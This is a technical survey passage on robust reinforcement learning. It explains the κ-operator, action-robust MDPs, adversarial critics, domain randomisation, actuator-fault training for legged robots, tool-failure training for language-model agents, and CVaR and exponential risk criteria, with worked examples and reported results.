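In Lee and Lee's test with altered pole masses, the method that performed best had trained against an adversary that took over the controls on one step in ten. Such an adversary is weaker than the opponent in minimax-Q, which acts at every step, but does more harm than a worn motor that occasionally drops a command. The adversary's strength is set by κ, the probability at each step that an attacker or a fault, rather than the agent, determines the action. One learning method can prepare the agent for either.

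*Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) develops a method of this kind for systems such as power grids and air traffic networks. When a few components fail or are attacked, the damage can spread to the rest of the system. These events are too rare for an agent to learn much about them from ordinary operation, and causing them deliberately on a working grid would risk the same damage.

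### The κ-operator

After a step from s to s′, ordinary Q-learning values s′ by its best action. Klima and colleagues change only this part of the update. To prepare for an attack, they use

V(s′) = (1 − κ) × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + κ × min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

With probability 1 − κ the agent is in control and takes the best action. With probability κ an attacker is in control and takes the worst. For a random failure, the average replaces the minimum:

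V(s′) = (1 − κ) × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + κ × average over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Suppose the dock robot has four actions in some state, with Q-values of 8, 6, 5 and −20. Q-learning values the state at 8. With κ = 0.1, the attack version gives 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−20) = 5.2. The failure version uses the average of the four values, −0.25, in place of −20 and gives about 7.18.

The general operator allows any number of outside controllers, each with its own policy and its own probability of taking control, which may depend on the state. A designer who expects eight faults and two attacks in every hundred steps can weight the maximum by 0.9, the average by 0.08 and the minimum by 0.02. The state is then worth 6.78.

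Chris Gaskett had published a very similar rule in 2003 as β-pessimistic Q-learning, where β plays the role of κ and is unrelated to the learning rate. Klima and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and present their operator as a generalisation, since Gaskett's rule corresponds only to the attack version. In their survey of safe reinforcement learning, García and Fernández (2015) class Gaskett's work among methods that judge a policy by its worst outcome.

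An older method in that class, which Matthias Heger proposed in 1994, has no setting for how often things go wrong. According to *SQT* (2024), Heger's algorithm estimates costs instead of rewards, and each update keeps the larger of the old and new estimates, so the estimates can never fall. If an action once led to a cost of 100, the agent treats it as costing at least 100 from then on, even if this happens only once in a million tries. With κ, a rare disaster instead counts in proportion to its probability.

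### Why the agent needs no practice at being attacked

In minimax-Q and the actor-disturber-critic, two players act at once on every step. With the κ-operator, only one controller acts at a time, and an attacker chooses from the same actions as the agent. A table of Q(s, a) is therefore enough, whereas minimax-Q needs an entry for every pair of actions and has to solve a linear program. The κ-operator also doesn't require training a disturber, because the attack is the action with the lowest value in the row for s′.

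The agent can therefore prepare for attacks without experiencing one. It learns what each action does, including the bad ones, by exploring, and the update uses those estimates to compute what an attacker would choose. The designer still has to supply κ and the attacker's aim. *Towards learning to best respond when losing control* (2018), an earlier paper from the same group, describes these assumptions as a prior belief about how the system might be compromised.

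Klima and colleagues considered adding a flag to the state to record who is in control. An ordinary learner could then discover the effect of attacks by itself. However, the flag would double the number of states, and the agent would have to experience attacks during training.

The method still depends on the agent having tried the harmful actions. If the dock robot has never stepped off the edge, the table entry for that step still holds its arbitrary starting value, and the minimum over actions may be arbitrary too. The robot can safely try that step in a simulator, but on a real dock it could be damaged. The method also covers only attackers who misuse the robot's own actions, so the table has no entry for a shove stronger than the robot's motors could produce.

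The usual form of the operator redraws the controller at each step, so it suits brief interruptions better than a hijacking that lasts ten steps. The group's first version of the idea, *Learning robust policies when losing control* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2018), came closer to a hijacking. It compared the outside controller to an "option", a ready-made policy that an agent can start and then follow for several steps, except that here the agent does not choose to start it. The 2019 paper leaves this extension to future work.

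### Why the estimates converge

As in the proof for minimax-Q, the central step is to show that the update never magnifies errors. Taking the maximum, the minimum or the average of a row of Q-values never magnifies errors, so neither does taking any weighted average of the three.

Klima and colleagues use this to prove that, for any fixed κ and under the usual conditions for Q-learning, their version converges to the best policy for an agent that loses control at that rate.

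They also prove that if κ falls to zero during training, the estimates converge to those of ordinary Q-learning. The operator changes the value of the next state by at most κ times the gap between its best and worst actions, so its effect disappears along with κ. A designer could use this to train cautiously at first and end with the best policy for undisturbed conditions.

Both proofs assume a discount factor below 1. The paper's experiments use no discounting, so the theorems don't cover them, although the method worked there as well.

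### Two routes past a drop

A small example shows how much the choice between modelling an attacker and modelling a fault can matter. The dock robot can take a short route of two steps beside the drop, each with a reward of −1, or a safe route with a total reward of −10. A fall gives a reward of −100 and ends the trip. Rewards are not discounted, and losing control on the safe route does no harm.

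Let f be the probability of falling at each step of the short route. Before the second step, the expected return is −(1 − f) − 100f, or −1 − 99f. Before the first step, it is

(1 − f) × (−1 − 1 − 99f) − 100f = −2 − 197f + 99f²

An attacker who gains control always makes the robot step off the edge, so f = κ. For a random failure, suppose the robot picks at random from four actions, one of which is fatal while the other three carry it forward safely. Then f = κ/4.

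| κ | Short route, attacks | Short route, random failures | Safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −3.96 | −2.49 | −10 |
| 0.05 | −11.60 | −4.45 | −10 |
| 0.10 | −20.71 | −6.86 | −10 |
| 0.20 | −37.44 | −11.60 | −10 |

At κ = 0.1, the robot should take the safe route if it expects attacks and the short route if it expects faults, although it loses control equally often in both cases. The short route stops being worthwhile when f reaches about 0.041, which happens at a κ of about 0.04 for attacks and 0.17 for faults. The threshold is higher for faults because only one lost command in four is fatal. If only one in ten were fatal, the robot could lose control on 41% of its steps before the safe route became the better choice.

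A designer may not know whether to expect attacks or random faults. Suppose κ is 0.1 and a trip has probability q of facing an attacker throughout and otherwise faces only random faults. The short route is then worth −20.71q − 6.86(1 − q), which falls below −10 once q exceeds about 23%. If attacks and faults can both occur on the same trip, with q as the share of losses that are attacks, the threshold is 22%. In this example, the robot should plan as if it faced an attacker even when a fault is three times as likely as an attack.

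The example also shows how much the robot loses when κ is wrong. If the designer sets κ to 0.1 and the true rate of attacks is 0.01, the robot takes the safe route and loses about 6 points per trip. If the designer sets it to 0.02 and the true rate is 0.1, the robot takes the short route and loses about 10.7. But the robot takes the safe route for any setting above 0.041, so a designer who expects attacks on 10% of steps can be wrong by a factor of two either way without changing the route.

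An attacker of this kind gets control at random times, whereas an adversary with a budget of strikes, as in "Specifying the disturbance", can choose its moment. With a single guaranteed strike, that adversary could let the robot take one step and then push it off, which would make the short route worth −101. At κ = 0.1, the random attacker gets no opportunity on 81% of trips. To model a person who waits until the robot has two feet in the air, the designer would have to use the general operator and make κ larger in the states where an attack is more likely.

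### The cliff and the puddles

Klima and colleagues tested the operator in two grid worlds. In one, the standard cliff-walking exercise, the agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one side. Each move gives a reward of −1, and a step over the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. In the usual version, with four rows and twelve columns, the shortest path runs along the edge and takes 13 moves. Staying one row further away takes 15 moves, and two rows further away takes 17.

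In the puddle world, two agents steer one robot from the top left corner to the bottom right. One controls vertical movement and the other horizontal movement, and the second can also jump two squares to the right. The rewards are the same as on the cliff, with puddles in place of the drop. An attacker can take over only one of the two agents at a time. If κ is the chance that this happens, the value of a state is

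V = (1 − κ) × max over a₁, a₂ of Q + (κ/2) × min over a₁ of max over a₂ of Q + (κ/2) × min over a₂ of max over a₁ of Q

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two agents' actions. Klima and colleagues describe an all-knowing attacker who moves last, but in this formula the healthy agent moves after the attacker. Reversing the order of the minimum and the maximum would describe a stronger attacker.

The comparison included ordinary Q-learning and two related algorithms, SARSA and Expected SARSA. SARSA values the next state by the action the agent actually takes there, which is sometimes exploratory. Expected SARSA averages the values of all the actions the agent might take there, weighted by their probabilities. Klima and colleagues added their operator to Q-learning and Expected SARSA, using the minimum in both.

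All the agents explored by taking a random action on 10% of steps. Expected SARSA therefore values the next state at 0.9 times the maximum plus 0.1 times the average, which is exactly the random-failure operator with κ = 0.1. It already accounts for a robot losing control on one step in ten, without modelling faults explicitly, so it is a much stronger baseline than Q-learning. Any advantage for the κ methods has to come from using the minimum instead of the average.

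In the first experiment, κ was 0.1 and the agents trained in three versions of each world: one without disturbances, one where a random action replaced the agent's choice 10% of the time, and one where an attacker replaced it 10% of the time. Over the first 100 episodes, the κ methods earned more than the others, especially under attack. Over 100,000 episodes, they still beat Q-learning and SARSA, and did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

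The second experiment is a better test of preparation without practice, because the agents trained for 100,000 episodes with no attacks and then faced them in 50,000 test runs. The attack probability ranged from 0.001 to 0.2 per state, and κ was set to match it each time. In the puddle world, Q-learning with the κ-operator did best over the whole range. On the cliff, the advantage over Expected SARSA, and sometimes over SARSA, disappeared in parts of the range. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the small number of sensible paths across the cliff world. There are only three, so two methods with different values can easily choose the same one.

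Even at κ = 0.001, agents using the operator found a path through the puddle world that was as short as Q-learning's but further from the water. Without disturbances, both paths earn the same return, so Q-learning does not favour either, but even a tiny κ gives the safer one a higher value.

In the last experiment, κ stayed at 0.1 while the true attack probability varied around that value. The κ methods beat all the standard methods in the puddle world. On the cliff they did about as well as SARSA, whose results varied widely between runs. Klima and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates small errors in κ. But the experiment covered only fairly frequent attacks, so it doesn't show what happens when a designer prepares for attacks on 10% of steps and attacks are actually very rare.

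### Replacing an action or blending it

In the same year, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, arrived at nearly the same model from the theory of games. They defined two kinds of problem. In a probabilistic action-robust MDP, an adversary replaces the agent's action with probability κ, as with the κ-operator. In a noisy action-robust MDP, the adversary interferes at every step but only partly. If the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses b, the environment carries out

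(1 − m) × a + m × b

where m is the adversary's share of the action. This requires actions that can be averaged, such as motor torques. Tessler and colleagues compare a replaced action to a sudden push, and a blended action to a constant force such as the extra weight of a heavier robot.

The probabilistic problem always has a deterministic optimal policy. To see why, write out what the two players are fighting over in state s:

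max over a of min over b of { (1 − κ) × Q(s, a) + κ × Q(s, b) }

Neither term contains both actions, so the agent can maximise the first without considering the adversary's choice, and the adversary can minimise the second without considering the agent's. The result is again the κ-operator. The agent has no reason to hide its intentions, because an adversary who knew them would still choose the same b.

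In the noisy problem, the agent tries to maximize Q(s, (1 − m)a + mb) and the adversary tries to minimize it. This single term contains both actions, so the adversary's best choice can depend on the agent's. Tessler and colleagues give an example with one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the action carried out. When m = 0.1 and the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, so the environment carries out 0.8 and the reward is 0.64, the most any fixed action can guarantee.

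If the agent flips a coin to choose between 1 and −1, the adversary must choose its action without knowing the result. Pushing in either direction then lowers the reward half the time and raises it the other half. The adversary's best choice is 0, which gives an expected reward of 0.9², or 0.81. When m is one half, the coin flip guarantees an expected reward of 0.25, while the best fixed action guarantees 0.

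The probabilistic problem is also a robust MDP, as described in "Specifying the disturbance". Its uncertainty set contains every model in which the agent's choice is carried out with probability 1 − κ and some other policy's choice with probability κ. Because κ defines this set, the designer doesn't have to write it down. Tessler and colleagues regard this as a major advantage over methods that need a range for every mass and friction coefficient. They accept that it is also a restriction, since some changes to a robot don't resemble interference with its actions.

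### Solving the game by policy iteration

Tessler and colleagues solve the probabilistic problem by alternating two steps:

1. Fix the adversary's policy and find the agent's best response to it. This is an ordinary MDP in which the adversary acts with probability κ.
2. Compute the value of every state under the two policies. Then, in each state, switch the adversary to the action with the lowest value.

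On the two-route dock with κ = 0.1, the adversary might start by doing nothing harmful. The agent then takes the short route, for a return of −2. In the second step, the adversary compares its options beside the drop and switches to stepping off the edge. The agent's best response is now the safe route, for a return of −10. The adversary finds nothing better, so the process stops.

The value generally starts above the solution and falls towards it, because the agent first faces an incompetent adversary and then a better one in each round. Tessler and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

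Tessler and colleagues also describe a softer version, in which the adversary moves only a fraction w of the way towards its new policy. The error then shrinks by the factor 1 − w + γw each round. With γ = 0.9 and w = 0.1, this factor is 0.99, so halving the error takes up to 69 rounds instead of 7. But they expect the softer version to be less sensitive to errors in the estimated values, though they leave the analysis to later work.

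The second step is harder for the noisy problem. The adversary can't simply pick the action with the lowest value, because that action depends on what the agent does. A small game in each state, like the one in minimax-Q, replaces the minimum.

### Robots in simulation

With continuous actions there is no list to search for the worst one, so Tessler and colleagues train a neural network to find it. Their method adds an adversary to DDPG. For the probabilistic problem, the critic learns from the target

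r + γ × [ (1 − κ) × Q(s′, agent's action) + κ × Q(s′, adversary's action) ]

The agent's network learns to raise Q, and the adversary's learns to lower it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this method loses the guarantees of policy iteration. For the noisy problem, it also searches only among deterministic policies, although the best policy may be stochastic.

They chose the settings on the hopper, one of several robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They tried values of κ and m from 0.01 to 0.2, trained each version from five random starts and tested it without an adversary on body masses not used in training. The probabilistic method performed best with κ between 0.1 and 0.15 and worse on either side. The noisy method was often competitive, but small changes to its settings could alter its performance drastically.

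Tessler and colleagues then fixed κ and m at 0.1 and applied both methods to other robots without further tuning. In testing, they changed the robots' masses and replaced some of their actions with random ones. Both methods beat DDPG in most tasks, usually even without any disturbance, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the adversary acts as regularisation, which discourages a network from relying on peculiarities of its training conditions.

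The exception was the inverted pendulum, a cart-and-pole task, where the probabilistic method did worse than ordinary DDPG. The test can't distinguish between two possible explanations. The settings were chosen for the hopper and may not suit the pendulum. Or the adversary may have been too strong, since one bad push can drop the pole, and an agent that keeps dropping it never learns to balance.

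Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the adversary has to act during training at all. They let the agent collect its data undisturbed and included the adversary only in the learning updates, much as Klima and colleagues do. This preserved most of the improvement for the noisy method, but the probabilistic method's improvement depended on the adversary acting during data collection as well.

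This result limits how far learning without attacks can be expected to work beyond small tables. An agent in a grid world can try all four moves in every square, so it soon learns what the worst one does. A walking robot has infinitely many possible actions, and its critic's value estimates are unreliable for actions far from any it has tried. An adversary that actually takes control gives the agent experience of such actions. It also helps the agent explore. The probabilistic method beat DDPG on the hopper even when Tessler and colleagues removed the random noise that DDPG normally needs for exploration.

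In the experiments, updating the agent several times for each adversary update also worked better than the reverse. In theory, it shouldn't matter which network trains more, because the probabilistic problem has the same solution whichever player moves first. Tessler and colleagues point out that the agent also received fewer updates in the reversed version, because total training time was the same.

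### How many episodes it takes

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, worked out how much data the probabilistic problem requires. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best worst-case return after a number of episodes on the order of

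S × A × H³ / ε²

This holds for small ε and omits logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than this order even in an ordinary MDP, which is the special case κ = 0. Preparing for an occasional attacker therefore needs no more data, up to those factors, than ignoring the attacker. General algorithms for zero-sum games can also solve the problem, but Liu and colleagues found that the bounds for these algorithms are higher by a factor of A or H², because the algorithms don't use the way the two players' choices separate.

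The algorithm, ARRLC, learns a model of the environment and keeps two estimates of every Q-value, one that is probably too high and one that is probably too low. The agent takes the action with the highest upper estimate, so it explores actions that might be good. With probability κ, a simulated adversary instead takes the action with the lowest lower estimate, which explores actions that might be disastrous. The two estimates converge as data accumulate. The gap between them at the starting state serves as a certificate, because with high probability the current policy's worst-case return falls short of the best possible by no more than this gap.

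The bound shows how the amount of data grows, but it is a poor guide to the actual amount. For a cliff world with 48 squares, four moves and 100 steps per episode, the formula gives 192 million episodes at ε = 1, before any constants. Liu and colleagues also give a version that learns no model. Its bound grows with H⁵ instead of H³, which adds a factor of 10,000 for 100-step episodes.

In tests on the cliff and the inverted pendulum, Liu and colleagues trained with κ = 0.2. They then replaced some actions with random ones or with those of a fixed opponent, which stepped towards the cliff or pushed the cart to the left. Overall, ARRLC earned much more reward than a similar algorithm without the adversary, and it learned faster than the method of Klima and colleagues. The fixed opponent was fairly weak, though, because it made the same move in every state, while the adversary in training looked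 for the most harmful move.

### Putting the adversary inside the critic

Training a second network against the first is expensive and sometimes unstable. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, avoid it for a problem close to the noisy one, in which an adversary can add a disturbance d of limited size to every action. They train a critic with the target

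r + γ × min over d of Q(s′, a′ + d)

where a′ is the policy's action in s′. The algorithm finds the minimum by starting from some d and adjusting it in small steps that lower Q, without leaving the allowed range. This is the same idea as reading the attack off the Q-table, adapted to actions that no table can list. Nie and colleagues prove that the exact version of the method converges to the best policy against the worst such adversary.

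In practice they also keep an ordinary critic and train the policy on a weighted mixture of the two, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary one. When the two critics would change the policy in conflicting directions, the algorithm removes from each change the part that directly opposes the other.

Nie and colleagues added the method to TD3 and compared it with plain TD3, TD3 trained under random action noise, and the two methods of Tessler and colleagues, for which they report the better score. Each cell gives the average return without disturbance, then under the strongest attack they tried.

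| Robot | TD3 | TD3 with random noise | Tessler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The new method had the highest score in every cell, although its lead under attack on the walker and the half-cheetah is smaller than the spread between runs. The older methods' low scores are harder to interpret. On the half-cheetah, these methods earned less without any disturbance than TD3 did under the strongest attack, whereas Tessler and colleagues had found that their adversary usually improved performance without disturbance. Tessler and colleagues had compared their methods with DDPG, which is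 weaker than TD3, so part of the gap may come from the underlying algorithm. The attacks also added small disturbances to every action and never replaced one, so they didn't test the situation the probabilistic method trains for.

Training with random noise, which needs no adversary or second critic, produced much of the new method's improvement under attack on three of the four robots. On the ant, it raised the return under the strongest attack from 719 to 2,130, about two-thirds of the way to the new method's 2,853. On the half-cheetah, it made no difference under that attack but raised the undisturbed return by about 1,400.

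## Training on random failures and giving weight to the bad outcomes

The random action noise in the tests by Nie and colleagues is one example of training on random failures. For any fault, the designer chooses a probability distribution over disturbances, the simulator draws from it, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average return.

The methods differ mainly in when the simulator makes the draw, which determines whether the policy can work out what has gone wrong.

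| | What the simulator draws | When | Can the policy infer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise | An error in each command | Every step | No, because past errors reveal nothing about the next one |
| Domain randomisation | Masses, friction, motor strength | Start of each episode | Yes, if it remembers how the robot responded |
| Actuator fault | Which joint fails, when and how badly | Once per episode | Yes, after the fault begins |

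### Noise on every action

Suppose the dock robot follows a line parallel to the edge. At each of 100 steps, noise throws it off the line by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the line is 10 cm from the edge, the robot has a 2.3% chance of going over at each step and a 90% chance over the whole trip. At 20 cm, the chance over the whole trip falls to 0.3%. Training with this noise teaches the robot to keep its distance, which it would otherwise have no reason to do.

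The noise matters because of the edge. In the linear steering problem of "Learning against a disturbing force in continuous control", which has no edge, stronger white noise did not change the best controller.

### Random masses and friction

Domain randomisation picks the physical parameters at random at the start of each episode and keeps them fixed until the next one. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) used it in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* to train Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. The parameters they randomised included the floor's friction coefficient, which ranged from 0.4 to 1.0, and the mass of the torso, which they changed by −5 to +10 kg.

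A policy with memory can estimate a fixed mass. If a force of 10 newtons accelerates a cart at 2 m/s², the cart's mass is 5 kg, and the policy can adjust its later pushes. Without memory, the policy needs a single way of acting that works across the whole range of masses.

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a policy performs. Their policy chooses a force and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals are better because they reduce communication. A backup controller takes over if the predicted next state crosses a safety limit. The mass is not an input to the policy. Haroon and colleagues trained one version at the normal mass and another with a mass drawn from 0.6 to 1.4 times normal, then tested both on a system 30% lighter than normal.

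| Task | Mass in training | Steps that needed the backup at 0.7 × mass | Mean interval at normal mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Fixed | 30.48% | 0.397 s |
| Pendulum | Random, ±40% | 0.00% | 0.389 s |
| Cart and pole | Fixed | 13.91% | 0.317 s |
| Cart and pole | Random, ±40% | 0.16% | 0.319 s |

Randomising the mass removed almost all the sensitivity and reduced the interval by at most 2% in normal conditions. It barely helped a simulated quadrotor, whose fixed-mass policy already needed the backup on no more than 0.2% of steps.

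The conditions favoured randomisation, since only one parameter varied and the test mass lay inside the training range. All the tests took place in simulation. The backup also kept the fixed-mass policies stable throughout, so the experiment measures how often the backup intervened, but not how often a policy would have failed without it.

### A motor that loses power

Gravina and colleagues also trained Kyon to keep walking when a motor fails. In each 20-second episode, the simulator picks one of the robot's 12 joints and a random moment, after which it multiplies that motor's torque by an efficiency k. Training starts with k = 0.25, so that the robot trains on partial failures first. Each time the robot follows its speed commands well enough with a given joint impaired, and doesn't fall, k for that joint drops by 0.0125, reaching zero (complete power loss) after 20 successes.

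On average, the fault starts halfway through an episode, so a robot that stays upright spends about half its training time with a damaged joint. Real motors fail far less often. The designers exaggerate the failure rate to give the policy enough practice, so the average return in training doesn't predict the average return in use.

The robot is not told which motor has failed. During training, the critic receives a list of the working joints, along with exact speeds and forces, while the actor receives only noisy readings of the kind available on the real robot. The actor compresses its recent readings into a short summary, and an extra term in the training objective rewards it for matching the critic's summary.

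Adding one past reading to the current one gave the largest improvement, and longer histories added little. The two readings are 20 milliseconds apart, which may be enough to show that a joint has stopped following its commands. But they also let the actor estimate joint speeds, which it otherwise doesn't receive, so part of the improvement may not come from detecting faults.

Knee failures were generally the hardest to handle, and the robot often responded by walking on three legs. After a hip failure, it could still use the affected leg for balance. In simulation, it climbed stairs and handled slopes of up to 13° with a failed motor. There is less evidence from the real robot, which kept walking on flat ground after losing the motor in its rear left knee.

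A joint swings freely if its motor loses power but locks in place if its gearbox jams. Training for a locked joint requires freezing its angle in the simulator, and a policy trained on one fault may not cope with the other. *FT-WBC* (2026) reports that later studies cover more joints, severities and failure modes than early ones, but designers still define these faults in advance. It adds that the problem is harder for a robot with an arm, because the arm shifts the centre of mass and needs the body's help to reach. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses expert policies for different conditions, including the loss of both hind legs, which forces the robot to drag its body.

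### Language-model agents whose tools fail

Language-model agents face similar faults when a search engine times out or a booking system returns an error. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) simulates these faults while training a 3-billion-parameter model on travel planning, by giving each tool call a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool is unavailable. The model was tested without these failures. Training failure rates of up to 5% barely affected the results, but a rate of 10% slowed training and clearly lowered the model's success rate.

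One reason is that failures add up over a long task. If a plan takes 20 tool calls and each fails 5% of the time, 36% of attempts avoid every failure. At a 10% failure rate, only 12% do. A model that hasn't yet learned to recover rarely finishes a task at that rate, so it has few rewards to learn from.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, leave at least half the training attempts undisturbed. In the others, a second language model makes the simulated user vague or inconsistent, or makes the tools return errors and misleading results. The noise increases only when the success rates of clean and disturbed attempts are within five percentage points of each other. The training algorithm scores each attempt against others at the same task, but it compares disturbed attempts only with each other, so that a sensible attempt doesn't score badly just because its tools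 failed.

The table gives average success rates on food-delivery tasks for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in up to half of attempts, rising gradually | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Noise in up to half of attempts, fixed level | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |

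Training with noise in every attempt gave worse results than training with no noise, even on the noisy test. Increasing the noise gradually mattered much less than including attempts without noise.

In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) based their failure distribution on real errors. They logged 177,700 tool responses on nine benchmarks, found 24,510 errors and sorted them into eight types. In training, they balanced the types so the agent also got practice with the rare ones.

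On customer-service tasks with faulty tools, Dong and colleagues' agent scored 38.4%, compared with 20.8% for EnvScaler, an agent of similar size trained in synthetic environments. Most of this lead came from greater general ability, since the agent also led by 62.1% to 37.9% when the tools worked. With faulty tools, it kept 62% of its normal score and EnvScaler kept 55%. Dong and colleagues also trained their agent on corrected versions of failed attempts, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of training on random errors. *PALADIN* (2025) relies on similar corrections, adding failures to recorded tool-use sessions and having a stronger model write the recovery steps.

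Agents can also become more robust to failures that were absent from training. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on requests with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions. In one part of the test, the agent's first tool call always returned an error, such as a timeout, and the agent then had another turn. These errors lowered the model's accuracy by 23.1 percentage points, compared with 31.5 for a model trained on clean data, so the drop was about 27% smaller. Accuracy without disturbances was about the same, at 64.3% and 63.8%.

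Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to persistence. Failures in which the agent stopped calling tools fell from 380 to about 240, while failures in which it made a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462.

### What an average can hide

Training on random failures can miss a disaster entirely. Suppose the dock robot is in danger only when its parcel is unusually heavy, the floor unusually slippery and the battery unusually weak. If each has an independent 5% chance, all three coincide on average in one episode out of 8,000. There is an 88% chance that a thousand training episodes will never include this combination.

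Even when training includes a disastrous case, good results in other cases can outweigh it. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) warn that domain randomisation may sacrifice performance under some parameters to improve it under others. Suppose one policy earns 100 with a light parcel and 0 with a heavy one, while another earns 45 with either. If both parcels are equally likely, randomisation favours the first policy, which averages 50.

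Conditional value at risk (CVaR) addresses this second problem by averaging only the worst outcomes. A gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.95 and −90 otherwise has an average of 5, so an agent that maximises the average prefers it to a guaranteed 4. The worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes is half losses and half wins, with an average of −40, so an agent that maximises the average of the worst tenth takes the guaranteed 4.

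For a return R and a worst fraction α, the definition is

CVaR = max over w of { w − E[max(w − R, 0)] / α }

The best w marks the boundary between the worst fraction and the rest. For the gamble, w is 10 and the expected shortfall below it is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the value at α = 0.1 is 10 − 5/0.1 = −40. The designer sets the level of caution by choosing α. The gamble is worth 5 at α = 1, 0 at α = 0.5 and −90 at α = 0.05. The certain 4 is better for any α below 0.83.

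### The adversary behind CVaR

An adversary who can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to ten produces the same −40. This adversary raises the chance of losing 90 from 0.05 to 0.5, so the chance of winning falls to 0.5 and the average is −40. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proved that the equivalence also holds for tasks with many steps. The adversary can change the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of its multipliers along any path can't exceed 1/α.

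This limit makes the adversary much weaker than one with a rectangular uncertainty set. Suppose the robot falls only if its main motor and then its backup motor fail, each with a 5% chance, for a combined probability of 0.25%. An adversary with a total budget of ten can raise that to 2.5%, while one that can multiply the probability of each failure by ten can raise it to 25%. Chow and colleagues compare their budget with Mannor and colleagues' cap on the number of deviations, since both prevent the worst from happening everywhere at once.

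CVaR is harder to optimise than an average. As *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) explains, the best policy generally depends on history, because CVaR applies to the total over a whole episode. Chow and colleagues get round this by adding one number, y, to the state. It is the worst fraction that the agent still has to prepare for, and it starts at α. In terms of rewards, their Bellman equation is

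V(s, y) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × min over m of Σ P(s′ | s, a) m(s′) V(s′, y × m(s′)) }

Here m(s′) is the adversary's multiplier for the probability of next state s′. It lies between 0 and 1/y, and the multiplied probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose y is 0.1 and the adversary makes a bad outcome ten times as likely. If that outcome occurs, y becomes 1. The adversary has then used up its budget, so the agent maximises its ordinary average from then on. If the adversary halved the probability of a good outcome and that outcome occurs, y falls to 0.05, and the agent becomes more cautious because the adversary can still do great harm.

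Since y can take any value from 0 to 1, Chow and colleagues compute V at selected values of y and interpolate between them. One run gives a policy for every level of caution.

Another option is to apply CVaR at every step instead of to the total. Chow and colleagues credit Osogami with showing that step-by-step risk measures of this kind correspond to a robust MDP with a rectangular set. In the two-motor example, this would mean planning for the 25% chance of a fall.

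### EPOpt: learning from the worst tenth

EPOpt, which Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues proposed in 2016, applies CVaR to domain randomisation:

1. Draw a set of simulators, say 100, from the chosen distribution.
2. Run the current policy in each one.
3. Rank the episodes by return and keep the worst ten.
4. Update the policy using only those ten.

Vinitsky and colleagues describe the result as a soft version of the minimax objective. In the parcel example, with α = 0.5, the policy that fails with heavy parcels scores 0 and the steadier one scores 45, so EPOpt favors the steadier one.

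The method throws away 90% of its episodes, and some of those it keeps may have gone badly by chance, under physics that the policy normally handles well. Small batches also tend to make a policy look safer than it is. For example, ten plays of the gamble have a 60% chance of containing no loss. And CVaR can't make up for a poor choice of distribution, because giving the worst outcomes ten times the weight has no effect on failures that the distribution gives zero probability.

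### An exponential penalty that leads to H-infinity control

Instead of discarding the good outcomes, a designer can keep them all and give the bad ones exponentially more weight:

choose π to maximise −(1/θ) × log E[exp(−θR)]

When θ is close to zero, this is almost the same as the average return, and a larger θ makes the agent more cautious. The gamble is worth 4.76 at θ = 0.001, 1.76 at θ = 0.01 and −60 at θ = 0.1, so the agent prefers the gamble at θ = 0.001 and the certain 4 at the two larger values.

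This criterion also corresponds to an adversary that can choose any probabilities but incurs a penalty of 1/θ for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original ones. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. At θ = 0.01, the adversary does best by raising the chance of a loss from 5% to 12.5%. This lowers the average return to −2.5, and adding the adversary's penalty of 4.3 gives a total of about 1.8.

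In 1973, David Jacobson used the exponential criterion to connect control under random noise with games against a disturber. Keith Glover and John Doyle extended the connection to H-infinity control in 1988. Suppose white noise of variance σ² acts on a robot, and an adversary adds a steady push w to it. In continuous time, this costs the adversary w²/(2θσ²) per unit of time. The disturber in H-infinity control pays η²w², and the two prices are equal when

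η² = 1 / (2θσ²)

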